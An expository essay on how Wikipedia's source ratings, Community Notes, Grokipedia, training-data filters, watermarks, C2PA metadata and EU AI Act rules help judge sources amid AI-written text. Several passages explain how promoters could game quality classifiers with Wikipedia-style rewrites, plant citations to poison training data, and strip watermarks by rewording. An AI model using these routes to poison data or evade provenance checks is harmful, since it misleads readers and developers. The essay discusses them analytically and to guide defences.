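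Suppose that *m* + *g* is 0.3 for everyone, and that raters belong to two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. In each camp, 80% find note A helpful. Note B pleases 95% of the first camp and 15% of the second. The model gives A an *h* of 0.5 and no slant. B gets an *h* of 0.25 and a slant of 0.4, so X publishes A and not B. If 90 of the 100 raters came from the first camp, a simple vote would have preferred B, by 87 to 80. (The real calculation also pulls estimates towards zero when there are few ratings.)

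Requiring agreement between people with opposed politics is a clever answer to a problem that Wikipedia's noticeboard leaves to the editor who closes the discussion. Such people are less likely than a group of allies to share the same mistakes. The requirement would also make bringing in four friends less effective, as long as the friends all rate alike.

Under this method, a correct note on a bitterly divided subject may never appear because one political camp rejects it. Agreement between camps also doesn't help if both trust the same false article, which could happen with a machine-written report about a car inspection.

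Notes also depend heavily on the work of professional fact-checkers. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, found that notes cite fact-checking organisations up to five times as often as earlier research had reported. Notes about broader misinformation narratives were twice as likely as other notes to cite them. The system scores notes and raters but not publications, so if raters reject a note because its source is a content farm, that rejection doesn't count against the site when another writer links to it.

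Since 2025, X has let AI programs write notes, while only people may rate them. This separates writing from judging more clearly than Wikipedia does, and a fluent but slanted AI note faces the same test as a human one. Notes succeed when people from both camps like them, so unless raters open the links, a high success rate wouldn't show that the linked pages support the notes. The most common failure in AI-written Wikipedia articles was that the cited pages didn't support the text. AI writers can also submit far more notes than people can carefully rate.

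### Grokipedia leaves the judging to a model

Grokipedia opened on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 articles that Grok, Musk's chatbot, had written or adapted from Wikipedia. It has no noticeboard and no volunteers to decide together which sources are reliable. Readers could see a log of Grok's changes to the Wikipedia text for the articles it adapted, but not for the ones it wrote itself.

Triedman and Mantzarlis collected nearly all the articles within three days and compared their citations with those of the matching Wikipedia articles. The table uses English Wikipedia's ratings, except in the last row, which uses scores from 0 to 1 that other researchers compiled from expert ratings of news sites.

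| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to generally reliable sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to generally unreliable sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to blacklisted sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles with at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to sites with an outside score of 0.6 or more | 27.4% | 21.3% |

Wikipedia cited generally reliable sources more than four times as often as generally unreliable ones, while Grokipedia cited them 1.4 times as often. Grokipedia also cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, and Wikipedia cited neither.

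The ninefold difference in articles with a blacklisted source overstates the gap. Grokipedia's articles cited about twice as many sources, so each had more chances to include a blacklisted one. As a share of all citations, blacklisted sources were nearly four times as common in Grokipedia.

Wikipedia's ratings also favour Wikipedia in this comparison, because its editors spent years removing the sources they had rated badly. Outside scores favour Wikipedia too, though by a smaller margin. A critic who thinks Wikipedia's ratings are politically biased could read the same table as evidence that Grokipedia had escaped the bias, but that would not easily justify Grokipedia's citing Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum.

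The list mostly rates news outlets and popular websites, so part of the fall in "generally reliable" citations may come from Grokipedia citing journals that nobody has rated. Of the 100 domains it cited most, 19 were academic, compared with two for Wikipedia, whose top 100 had more news organisations. On each site, over 80% of citations went to sources outside the three rating categories in the table. Grokipedia also relied more on social media and other user-written sites. Nine of these were in its top 100 and made up 2.8% of all its citations, while Wikipedia's top 100 included five, which made up 1.5%.

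The articles that Grokipedia had merely adapted were much closer to the originals. About 56% carried a notice crediting Wikipedia, and some text was identical. An article without the notice, on an Indian power station, repeated Wikipedia's grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996". Among articles without the notice, 11.7% cited a blacklisted source, compared with 0.9% of their Wikipedia counterparts. Grok apparently chose worse sources when it departed further from Wikipedia's text, whose sources people had chosen.

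All these figures describe the site in its first days, with the model of that time, so they are weak evidence of how well a late-2026 model would choose sources. The study also did not check whether the cited pages supported the statements. Triedman is a part-time contractor for Wikimedia's commercial arm, though the study was independent of it.

Grokipedia contained 1,050 links to conversations that people had held with Grok and shared on X, a problem with its design more than with the model. The article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, cited one of these conversations in its opening section. The user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him, and Grok had ended its reply by describing the results as "some solid, some speculative". The encyclopedia then included the claim with a footnote, so Grok was citing its own output. The sourcing for the coati's false name was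 also circular, but it required a newspaper as an intermediary.

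## Using the community's judgments to select training data

A language model learns much of what it knows from web pages, and its developers have to decide which pages to use. Wikipedia editors make a similar decision when they choose a source, but developers have billions of pages to judge, so software makes nearly all the decisions. Wikipedia's ratings, edit histories and archived arguments are a large public record of people judging sources, which makes them an obvious resource for selecting training data. Developers have used Wikipedia for this purpose, but they relied on its citations and prose rather than its ratings.

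### From a web crawl to a training set

Developers who publish their methods usually start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each step for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model's developers began with 104 crawls that ran up to the end of 2024.

| Step | What it removes | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Nothing yet | 252.6 billion |
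| Blocked addresses and simple rules | Spam and adult sites, very short or long pages, repetitive text, pages not in English | 38.8 billion |
| Exact duplicates | Identical documents | 12.8 billion |
| Near duplicates | Copies that differ only slightly, for example in their headers | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated passages | Boilerplate inside documents | 9.7 billion |

A program then sorts the remaining documents into 24 topics, and a quality classifier scores each document. The developers divide every topic into 20 tiers by score and decide how often the model will see each tier. In one of their examples, they discard the bottom 40% of documents and repeat the top 5% seven times. To choose the mix of topics, they trained many small models on different mixtures and compared the results, which led them to use much more text about science and software.

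*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines a document's "quality" as a classifier's prediction of how useful it will be for training, which is a proxy for how well the finished model does on benchmarks. The classifier doesn't check a page's statements against any source, so a well-written page of invented facts can score highly.

Removing duplicates can also hide where a text came from. When several pages have nearly the same text, the Olmo 3 pipeline keeps the one with the latest crawl date, which may be a content farm's copy of a newspaper article. If developers then remove the content farm, they lose the article too, so they should remove bad sites before removing duplicates. Deduplication will probably miss an AI rewrite of the article, because its wording is too different to count as a near duplicate.

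### Wikipedia as text and as a guide

Wikipedia's own articles are a small part of the training text. They made up 4.5% of the mix for Meta's first LLaMA model, released in February 2023, which was trained on them about two and a half times. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks make up only 0.04% of Olmo 3's mix. Most of that drop is because Olmo 3's developers used less of Wikipedia. They included only the regular and simplified English editions and didn't repeat the articles, while LLaMA's developers included 20 languages. The rest is because Olmo 3's mix is about four times as large.

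Wikipedia had a larger influence on LLaMA as a guide to selecting other pages. Two-thirds of the training mix came from Common Crawl, which Touvron, Lavril and colleagues filtered with a simple classifier (*LLaMA*, 2023). They trained it to distinguish pages that Wikipedia articles cite from random web pages, then discarded every page it didn't group with the cited ones. *Dolma* (2024) describes another filter that LLaMA's developers used, which scored pages by how closely their text resembled Wikipedia's.

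The classifier used the work of Wikipedia's editors on a huge scale, but only the citations they had added. According to the published description, any page used as a reference counted as a good example, with no exception for sources that editors had deprecated. The classifier selected pages by their resemblance to these examples, so it could accept a page that no Wikipedia article had cited.

That was a reasonable shortcut in 2023 because the crawls dated from 2017 to 2020, when it took effort to produce a page that looked like a news report or a reference work. Chatbots have since made that effort unnecessary. Wikipedia's editors have the same problem with polished contributions.

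### What the newer pipelines do

Many developers have stopped using Wikipedia's citations as their model of a good page. The widely used DCLM classifier's good examples are AI-generated instructions and answers, along with popular answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. None come from Wikipedia or books, as *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out. Wikipedia's editors would reject nearly all of the classifier's examples as sources, because they are either machine-written or self-published. Olmo 3's classifier uses the same two collections and adds two sets of chatbot conversations. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines the DCLM classifier with one of its own, which also learned partly from AI-generated text.

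Some multilingual work still uses Wikipedia to select training data. The classifier in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) is trained on several collections, including one built from Wikipedia articles in many languages and another that pairs people's questions with sentences from Wikipedia. It therefore depends on the quality of the smaller editions, some of which are full of uncorrected machine translations.

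Lists of web addresses play a modest role in selecting training data. *CuraWeb* (2026) starts with 184.9 billion documents, removes exact copies, leaving 41.4 billion, and then drops 2.3 billion more using a list of spam and adult sites. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) blocks known malicious sites. Neither list is meant to catch a well-presented website full of machine-written news.

Developers also reuse each other's filters. *OPEN-1B* (2026) takes most of its text from two collections released in 2024, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, and relies largely on their creators' filtering. Someone's choice of good examples in 2024 can therefore still affect a model in late 2026.

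FineWeb-Edu uses a classifier that scores pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A large language model scored a sample of pages, and the classifier, a much smaller model, was trained to imitate those scores. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested whether such classifiers reward content or presentation. They had an AI model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, telling it to keep the information unchanged. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages went from a score of two or less to passing the usual threshold of three.

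The rewriting model may have added or dropped some information, so presentation may not explain the whole increase. The researchers also had people score 100 pages whose scores had changed a lot. On average, people scored them 0.77 points lower than a large language model did. The small classifiers probably score pages too high partly because they were trained on that model's scores. A promoter who wants a page in a training set could exploit this by asking a chatbot to make the page sound like an encyclopedia.

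Developers could instead train directly on the pages that Wikipedia cites. For *MegaWika 2*, Barham, May and Van Durme (2025) collected 87 million different web addresses from citations in 50 language editions, of which only 1.4 million were also in FineWeb-Edu. They counted only exact matches, so the true overlap is somewhat larger. They could retrieve usable text for only about a quarter of the addresses, because many pages had disappeared or were behind paywalls. More than a quarter of all citations had no web address, as with many books. A training set made from the retrievable text would favour free websites over the books and subscription newspapers that editors often prefer.

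### Three ways to apply a rating

A developer can use the ratings to exclude badly rated sites, include less of their text, or label it. Exclusion is the simplest option and suits content farms, whose text is either copied or unreliable. It is a worse choice for propaganda outlets, because a model trained without propaganda may be poor at recognising it.

If a training pipeline already decides how often to repeat each document, a developer can easily adjust it to include less text from unreliable sites. For example, it might include every page from generally reliable sites twice, but only half of the pages from generally unreliable ones. This limits the harm from a mistaken rating, but it doesn't show the model which of the included pages are less reliable.

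A developer can label each document by putting its publisher's name and rating at the start, so the model can learn that some publishers' claims often conflict with others'. Labeling preserves the most information, but it takes more work because the developer has to test whether the model uses the labels when it answers a question. Most web pages would also have no rating.

The developer also has to decide which years a rating covers. CNET's worst rating applies only from November 2022, so excluding the whole site would discard many years of good technology reporting. But a crawl records only when a program copied a page, so a copy from 2024 may contain an article from 2015. An older copy is more useful, because one made in 2019 can't contain anything published later. Developers could use such copies to identify CNET articles that predate the change, but a pipeline that keeps only the newest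 copy of each text will have discarded those older copies.

Editors blacklist many sites for reasons other than unreliability, such as spam. D'Ignazi and colleagues counted 569 blacklisted domains among the 1,193 on the English list in March 2023. A developer who treats every blacklisted site as unreliable will discard some text for reasons unrelated to its reliability.

The archived discussions contain editors' complaints, which a language model could sort into categories such as fabrication, advertising, copying and machine writing. The developer could then exclude sites that copy and label partisan ones. Someone would still have to check a sample, because other editors refuted some of the accusations. For sites without a discussion, the developer could use edit histories, which are less accurate than the ratings but show how long citations to a site last.

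### An example with 3% machine-written pages

Suppose a developer repeats LLaMA's method today, using a million pages cited by Wikipedia as good examples and a million random pages as ordinary ones. Suppose 3% of the cited pages, or 30,000, are machine-written. This assumed share is well below the 24% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for all crawlable pages, because many citations are older than chatbots and editors remove some of the worst sites.

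The effect on the classifier depends mostly on when the random pages were collected. If they come from August 2026, about 240,000 of them contain AI text, so typical AI phrasing is eight times as common among the random pages as among the good examples, and the classifier learns to count it against a page. If the developer instead reuses random pages from before chatbots, almost none of them contain that phrasing. If 0.1% do by coincidence, AI phrasing is 30 times as common among the good examples, and the classifier learns to treat it as a sign of quality.

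Removing badly rated sites from the good examples reduces the share of machine-written pages very little. In the comparison with Grokipedia, 2.9% of Wikipedia's citations went to generally unreliable sources, which would be 29,000 of the million pages. If 6,000 of those are machine-written, removing all 29,000 leaves 24,000 machine-written pages out of 971,000, which lowers their share from 3% to 2.5%.

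The developer gets a much better result by adding 100,000 known machine-written pages to the old random pages used as bad examples (last row of the table).

| Good examples (share machine-written) | Other examples (share with AI phrasing) | AI phrasing is more common in |
|---|---|---|
| Cited pages (3%) | Random pages from 2026 (24%) | The other examples, 8 times |
| Cited pages (3%) | Random pages from before chatbots (0.1%) | The good examples, 30 times |
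| Cited pages without badly rated sites (2.5%) | Random pages from before chatbots (0.1%) | The good examples, 25 times |
| Cited pages without badly rated sites (2.5%) | Old random pages plus 100,000 machine-written ones (9.2%) | The other examples, nearly 4 times |

So a bad rating may be more useful for training the classifier than for deciding which few examples to delete. The problem in the second row is probably worse for the DCLM classifier, because many of its examples of good text were deliberately generated by AI.

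The calculation is based on phrasing alone, while a real classifier uses many features of a page, so a machine-written article that otherwise looks like a news report may still get a high score. A classifier that penalises AI phrasing will also reject honest text that somebody polished with a chatbot, and the work of people who happen to write that way.

Most of the 24,000 machine-written pages that remain are either on sites nobody has rated or single articles in respectable newspapers. A detector that judges whole sites could find many of the pages on unrated sites. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) scores 15 pages from each site and combines the results, since errors on single pages tend to cancel out. In the paper's tests, this method missed about 2% of mostly machine-written sites and wrongly flagged 0.12% of the others.

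If half of the 24,000 pages are on such sites, the method would remove nearly all of those and reduce the share to about 1.3%, but it would also remove about 1,100 human-written pages. These estimates are optimistic because the free detector they use doesn't recognise text from the newest models. They found that a commercial detector would, but it costs more than 300 times as much. Neither method would help much with an AI-generated article in a newspaper whose other articles are human-written.

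Cleaning up the examples doesn't remove the bad sites from the crawl, either. The developer has to filter those out separately, and there are many. Of the English-language sites sampled from January to July 2026, He and Govindan classified 20.9% as mostly machine-written, up from 2.0% in late 2022.

### Few sites, an encyclopedia's needs, and inherited bias

The ratings cover only a tiny fraction of the web. D'Ignazi and colleagues found 376,566 source domains in the Wikipedia articles they studied, over 300 times the number on the list. The rated sites include some very large publishers, so their share of the text is larger than their share of the domains, but most pages in a crawl would still have no rating.

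How a developer treats unrated sites can matter more than the ratings themselves. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) describes a system that searches for evidence about news stories and looks up each website in a large collection of outside ratings. It gives any site missing from the collection a trust score of zero, the lowest possible, and one of its filters accepts only scores of at least 0.7. An excellent local newspaper that nobody has rated therefore fails that filter along with the worst propaganda. Developers would do better to treat a missing rating as unknown and judge the site some other way.

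Wikipedia's editors also rate publications on whether they can support a statement in an encyclopedia, while a developer may want text for other reasons. Urban Dictionary fails the editors' test, but a model could learn slang from it. Wikipedia's rules also exclude most forums and personal blogs, which show how people talk, argue and fix computers. The ratings are therefore best suited to selecting text that a model is supposed to learn facts from, such as news, medicine and biography.

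If the ratings are politically biased, as critics on the right argue, excluding badly rated sites would pass the bias on to the model. The bias would also be harder to see, because a chatbot's users can't tell which newspapers its developer left out, whereas Wikipedia readers who disagree with a rating can read the arguments for it. Labeling badly rated sites instead of excluding them would reduce this problem because the model would still be trained on both sides' reporting.

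Some evidence suggests that Wikipedia's gaps affect models. *Polyglot or Not?* (2023) tested how well LLaMA recalled facts in different languages and compared the results with samples of each language's Wikipedia. The model did better in languages whose articles mentioned more of the subjects in the test, with a correlation of 0.78. Languages with fuller Wikipedias probably also have more text elsewhere on the web, so Wikipedia may not be the main cause.

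Developers who ignore Wikipedia's source ratings can still end up with biased training data. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that FineWeb-Edu's classifier strongly favours some subjects, such as science, over others. Nobody held a public discussion about that preference. Developers comparing the two should consider how easily each one's mistakes can be found and corrected, and Wikipedia's ratings are better in that respect.

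### Reasons to manipulate the ratings

When Wikipedia editors downgraded CNET, staff at its owner worried that its search rankings could suffer. If AI developers also used the ratings to choose training data for chatbots, publishers would have another reason to send people into the rating discussions. Even a large discussion involves only a few dozen editors, so a company could afford to try to influence one.

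With LLaMA's method, a promoter can make a page a good example by citing it in a Wikipedia article, without influencing a rating. This works if the developer copies Wikipedia before an editor removes the citation. Editors took a median of 45 days to remove citations even to sources they had already deprecated or blacklisted. Developers could protect themselves by using only citations that have lasted a year, and would lose little except recent news. They could also ignore rating changes that are only a few weeks old, since editors may still be disputing them.

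Propagandists have already placed links to their sites on Wikipedia. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. In March 2025 the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst reported nearly 2,000 links to the network on Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. The same month, NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sites, asked ten chatbots about false claims the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers.

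Alyukov and colleagues found a much lower rate later that year in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. The four chatbots they tested repeated disinformation in 5% of answers and referred to the network's sites in 8%, mostly on narrow questions that better sources hadn't covered. The difference may come largely from the choice of questions, since NewsGuard built its test around the network's own claims.

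Neither study shows that the links on Wikipedia caused the false answers. Chatbots can search the web while they answer, so they may have found the sites directly. In that case, filtering the training data would not have helped. Both studies tested chatbots that are now more than a year old.

### What AI text does to a model

Developers may need to filter out AI text if it harms the models trained on it. The best-known evidence of harm is the "model collapse" result that Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues reported in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church builders, the first model continued with church architecture, but by the fifth generation the text was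 about something translated into more than 100 languages.

Rare information disappears first because a sample can miss it by chance. Suppose one page in a million mentions a certain village festival, and a model reproduces every subject at exactly the right rate. If it writes a million new pages, the chance that none of them mentions the festival is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. If none does, a successor trained only on those pages cannot learn about the festival, and neither can any later model in the chain.

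The result depends heavily on discarding the human text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) kept all the earlier data, added each round's AI text to it, and found that collapse no longer occurred. In the festival example, every new model would still learn from the original page.

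Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, so researchers could look at the same graph and disagree about whether a model had collapsed. They argue that the predictions of catastrophe mostly assume that developers delete their old data, which they don't. They still consider the loss of rare information a real danger.

The theory behind keeping human data to prevent model collapse is not settled. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as the share of human data shrinks towards zero. It also shows that models can collapse very quickly in artificial cases that break those assumptions. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) emphasizes that the share of human data must be high enough, and *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) warns that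 a small, fixed share may not be enough. Nobody has established a minimum share that works for every kind of model.

Some AI text can help train models. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of human and AI text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third AI-rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same performance five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Models trained only on textbook-style material that AI had written from scratch did much worse. The study covers only one round of training and models of up to 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

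A rephrased page still contains information from people, as does a news article that a model drafted from a reporter's notes. But Kang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted human text, so their results don't show whether the models learned more false statements.

Model collapse therefore seems a weak reason to filter training data, at least for developers who keep their human data. Models have improved greatly since 2024 even though the share of AI text on the web has risen quickly. False statements are a better reason. If a dozen content farms repeat an invented fact about an obscure company, a model may learn it without becoming less fluent, and there may be no accurate page to correct it. Wikipedia's judgments could help because editors look for invented facts and copied claims, which quality classifiers aren't designed to find.

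### What Wikipedia gets back

Anyone may reuse Wikipedia's text for free under its licence, including to train AI models. The Wikimedia Foundation also sells Wikimedia Enterprise, a service that supplies the content to large companies in a more convenient form. According to *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski and Valdelli, 2026), the service started in 2021 with Google as its first paying customer. Google had previously donated more than $10 million in total, but could have stopped at any time. In January 2026 the Foundation announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity were customers too.

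Contracts provide more dependable income than donations, and the money helps run the servers and develop the software that editors use. The editors are volunteers, so those who spend weeks arguing about a source don't get a share. Companies can also use the ratings without a contract, because the perennial sources list and the archives are public.

Wikipedia also used to get readers in return. Search engines sent people to its articles, and some of them became donors or editors. Tarkowski and Valdelli report that search engines' share of Wikipedia's human traffic fell from 48% in 2022 to 36% in 2025, and that a drop in visits from Google explains nearly all of the overall decline in human visitors. Across the websites that use the internet company Cloudflare, Google copied two pages for every visitor it sent in 2020 and 18 by mid-2025. With fewer readers, Wikipedia may eventually have fewer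 editors to rate a growing number of bad sources.

Tarkowski and Valdelli, whose paper Wikimedia's Swiss association commissioned, want companies to give back more than money. A company that has already run a detector over millions of websites could usefully tell editors which of the suspicious ones Wikipedia cites, and editors could check them before deciding anything. This would take the company little extra work and would help with the weakest part of Wikipedia's process, noticing bad sources in the first place. Volunteers may soon be able to do some of this work themselves, because He and Govindan plan to release their code and data.

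## What records of origin can add

An AI detector can only estimate from the wording whether a model wrote a page. A record made when somebody wrote or published the page would be better evidence, and since August 2026 EU law has required AI companies to create one kind of record like this. But knowing where a text came from doesn't show whether it is true.

Knowing where a text came from is different from knowing whether it is accurate. *Der Spiegel* published Claas Relotius's fabricated articles under his name, so readers knew who had written them. Readers can also trust the figures on an unsigned web page of local election results if every figure matches the official count, even if nobody knows who or what wrote the page.

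### Signed metadata

The main standard for signed metadata comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Software that creates or edits a file attaches a manifest, a statement of what made the file and how, and signs it with a secret key. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the signature makes tampering evident, but whoever checks it must still decide whether to trust the signer. Forging another publisher's signature would require its key, but a dishonest publisher can sign a false statement with its own. Taking a screenshot or changing the file format is often enough to remove the manifest.

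Plain text is a harder case because it has nowhere to put a manifest. Older C2PA guidance recommended storing the manifest separately. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) explains that a newer version of the C2PA standard hides it in the text. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes 256 invisible characters called variation selectors, which normally adjust how the preceding character looks. A byte also has 256 possible values, so software can write any manifest as a string of these characters, one per byte.

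Constable and Hadley, who work on Unicode, object that the C2PA design breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors. Unicode has also abandoned similar uses of invisible characters. These characters can interfere with searching, although Constable and Hadley think the C2PA design is unlikely to cause that problem.

According to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, version 2.4 of the C2PA standard also covers web pages and structured text. A newspaper could therefore sign its articles, and a Wikipedia editor could check whether anyone had altered them since. The method is so new that editors can't conclude anything from a missing signature. AI companies mostly attach C2PA manifests to images and other files, and use watermarks for text.

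### Watermarks in a model's word choices

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. Often several words, such as "overcast" and "grey", would do equally well, and a random number settles the choice. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that watermarking instead bases the choice on a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers can't see any difference, but someone with the key can check how closely the text matches the choices the key favors.

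Suppose that half the words in ordinary text match the key by chance, compared with 60% in watermarked text. A watermarked passage of 100 words would have about 60 matches, but nearly 3% of ordinary passages would have at least that many. A watermarked passage of 400 words would have about 240 matches, and only one ordinary passage in 25,000 would have as many. Short passages are therefore hard to judge, as are passages full of names and figures, where the model has few words to choose from.

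Editing quickly weakens the watermark. OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages when set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text, but only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). A drop that steep makes sense if each word choice depends on the words before it. If it depends on the previous two, a word's signal survives only when all three words are unchanged. With a quarter of the words changed at random, that is true of 0.75³, or about 42%, of them. Losing the other 58% of the signal would reduce an 80% catch rate to about 16%.

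Completely rewriting a text removes its watermark. InfoQ (2026) reports that soon after companies introduced the marks, free tools spread for removing hidden data and rewording marked text.

A watermark also doesn't show that a model supplied the facts. Anthropic's watermark can't be used to tell an article Claude wrote from one it heavily edited, and Claude's translations carry it too. A good foreign reporter's article could therefore test positive after Claude translates it.

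By December 2026 Anthropic was marking text from its current models worldwide, and from many older ones. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that the mark may be unreliable in some older models if a developer changes certain settings. Google watermarks most of its AI-generated text, according to Information Age. OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text only in the EU. Companies that use OpenAI's models in their own software can choose to turn the watermark on, but the owner of a content farm has no reason to do so.

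Most Wikipedia editors can't check for these marks, because Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their text detectors to approved organisations. Anthropic's eligible groups include fact-checkers, researchers and EU civil society groups, so an association such as Wikimédia France might qualify, but an anonymous volunteer probably wouldn't. Each detector also works only on text from its own company's models, so a negative result doesn't rule out that another company's model wrote the text.

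### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act gives AI companies and publishers different duties. AI companies must mark generated text in a form that software can read, and must provide a way to detect the mark. Many have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, which had about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. The code requires watermarks in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

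The marking duty doesn't cover standard editing such as grammar correction. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list AI translations as another example of what is exempt. This is a significant gap for Wikipedia, because many of the first machine-written French sites that Next found had translated articles from real news organisations.

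Publishers have to tell readers when AI generated or manipulated a text that informs the public on a matter of public interest, such as a summary of a town council's decision. They are exempt if somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it. Under the guidelines, the review must at least include fact-checking. A spelling check, a review by another AI system or a cursory approval isn't enough. The exemption lapses if AI makes substantive changes after an editor has approved the text.

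The EU postponed only one part of these duties, by four months, for AI systems that were already on the market.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Publishers must disclose unreviewed AI text on matters of public interest, and AI companies must mark the output of new systems |
| 2 December 2026 | AI companies must also mark the output of systems that were on the market before 2 August |
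| 2 February 2027 | Companies that signed the code must make their watermark detectors work together |

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. Texts published before 2 August 2026 don't need a label.

The exemption for publishers is close to what Wikipedia's editors mean by editorial control, but it makes a missing label hard to interpret. A person may have written the article, the publisher's staff may have checked a model's draft, or the publisher may be breaking the law. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) notes that the code doesn't require publishers to record each review, so even an honest publisher may be unable to show that anyone checked the article a Wikipedia editor wants to cite.

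The duty to name somebody may help Wikipedia editors more than the label does. Under the guidelines, publishers who use the exemption should make it easy to find the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility. A Wikipedia editor can then ask that person how the publication checks its articles.

Newspapers rarely disclosed AI use before these rules applied, and the fines may not change content farms' behaviour much. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. A content farm with a turnover of €200,000 would therefore risk at most €6,000, and only if the authorities could find its owner.

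### Web archives

The Wayback Machine, run by the nonprofit Internet Archive, saves dated copies of web pages. Its software adds more than a billion addresses a day, according to *L'enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l'IA* (Fines Schlumberger, 2026). A saved copy is good evidence that a page contained certain words on a certain date, but it doesn't show who wrote them or how long they had been there. A publisher can't add an older copy to the archive, but site owners can ask the Internet Archive to remove copies.

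News sites can also block the archive's software from the start. More than 340 American news sites, most of them local, now do. They say that AI companies could use the archive to get their articles for free, but Fines Schlumberger reports that none of the sites has provided evidence of a company doing so. The *New York Times* blocks the archive's software. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) describes a milder approach at the *Guardian*, which lets the archive copy its articles but keeps them out of the public search page.

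This makes three kinds of checking harder for Wikipedia's editors. If a cited article disappears, nobody can check an archived copy to see whether it supported the statement. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of web pages from 2013 had disappeared ten years later. If the article is still online but doesn't contain the statement, an editor can't tell whether the contributor misread it or the newspaper changed it afterwards. Editors also lose the archived dates that help them spot circular sourcing.

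Tarkowski and Valdelli argue that links to freely available sources made Wikipedia's verifiability policy practical on a large scale. Editors can still cite library databases and printed newspapers, but those footnotes take much longer to check. Editors can also copy the supporting sentence into the citation, but that helps only if others trust the person who copied it.

The blocking is especially unfortunate at local newspapers. AI text is more common there than at large newspapers, so an archive of their pages from before chatbots would be particularly useful. The owner of a content farm, by contrast, may be happy to let anyone copy it.

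### Wikipedia's own history

Wikipedia's page histories are more complete than any web archive because they include every edit. Ordinary contributors can't backdate an edit or delete an old version, although administrators can hide one from the public.

A page's edit history shows when a sentence entered Wikipedia, but not where the contributor got it. The contributor may be using a false name and may have pasted the sentence from a chatbot. The date is still useful for tracing the origin of text elsewhere. If a passage was in Wikipedia in 2019, a modern chatbot didn't write it, and a website that published the same passage in 2025 probably copied it.

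### What gets lost when somebody copies the text

Most of these records are attached to something other than the words. A manifest is usually attached to a file, an AI label to a web page, and an archived copy to a web address. When somebody copies three paragraphs into a new page, none of these records are copied with them. The same is true of Wikipedia's edit history when another site copies an article.

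An invisible manifest can survive copying, but many programs clean up unusual characters when they save text. A watermark survives better because it is in the choice of words. Even so, a content farm can have another model reword a watermarked article. The new version will have no trace of the first company's mark, so an editor who wants the original's records has to find the original.

### An unfamiliar news site

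Suppose an editor finds a citation to an unfamiliar news site. The site has no signed metadata, its archived copies start in 2024, and it publishes 200 articles a day.

The missing metadata doesn't help the editor, since most honest news sites don't sign their text either, but the archive is more useful. If the site says it was founded in 1998 and the archive has no copies from before 2024, the editor should ask why. The owner may have invented the date, moved the site from another address or had older copies removed. The editor can also compare the first copies with recent ones. If the site went from ten articles a day in 2024 to 200 a day in March 2025 with the same five reporters, it might have started using a chatbot or signed a new contract with a news agency.

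The site has no AI labels. If it publishes for readers in the EU, the editor can look for whoever holds editorial responsibility and ask who checks the articles. A specific answer that the editor can confirm would count in the site's favour. If there is no name or no reply, the editor has no evidence of editorial control.

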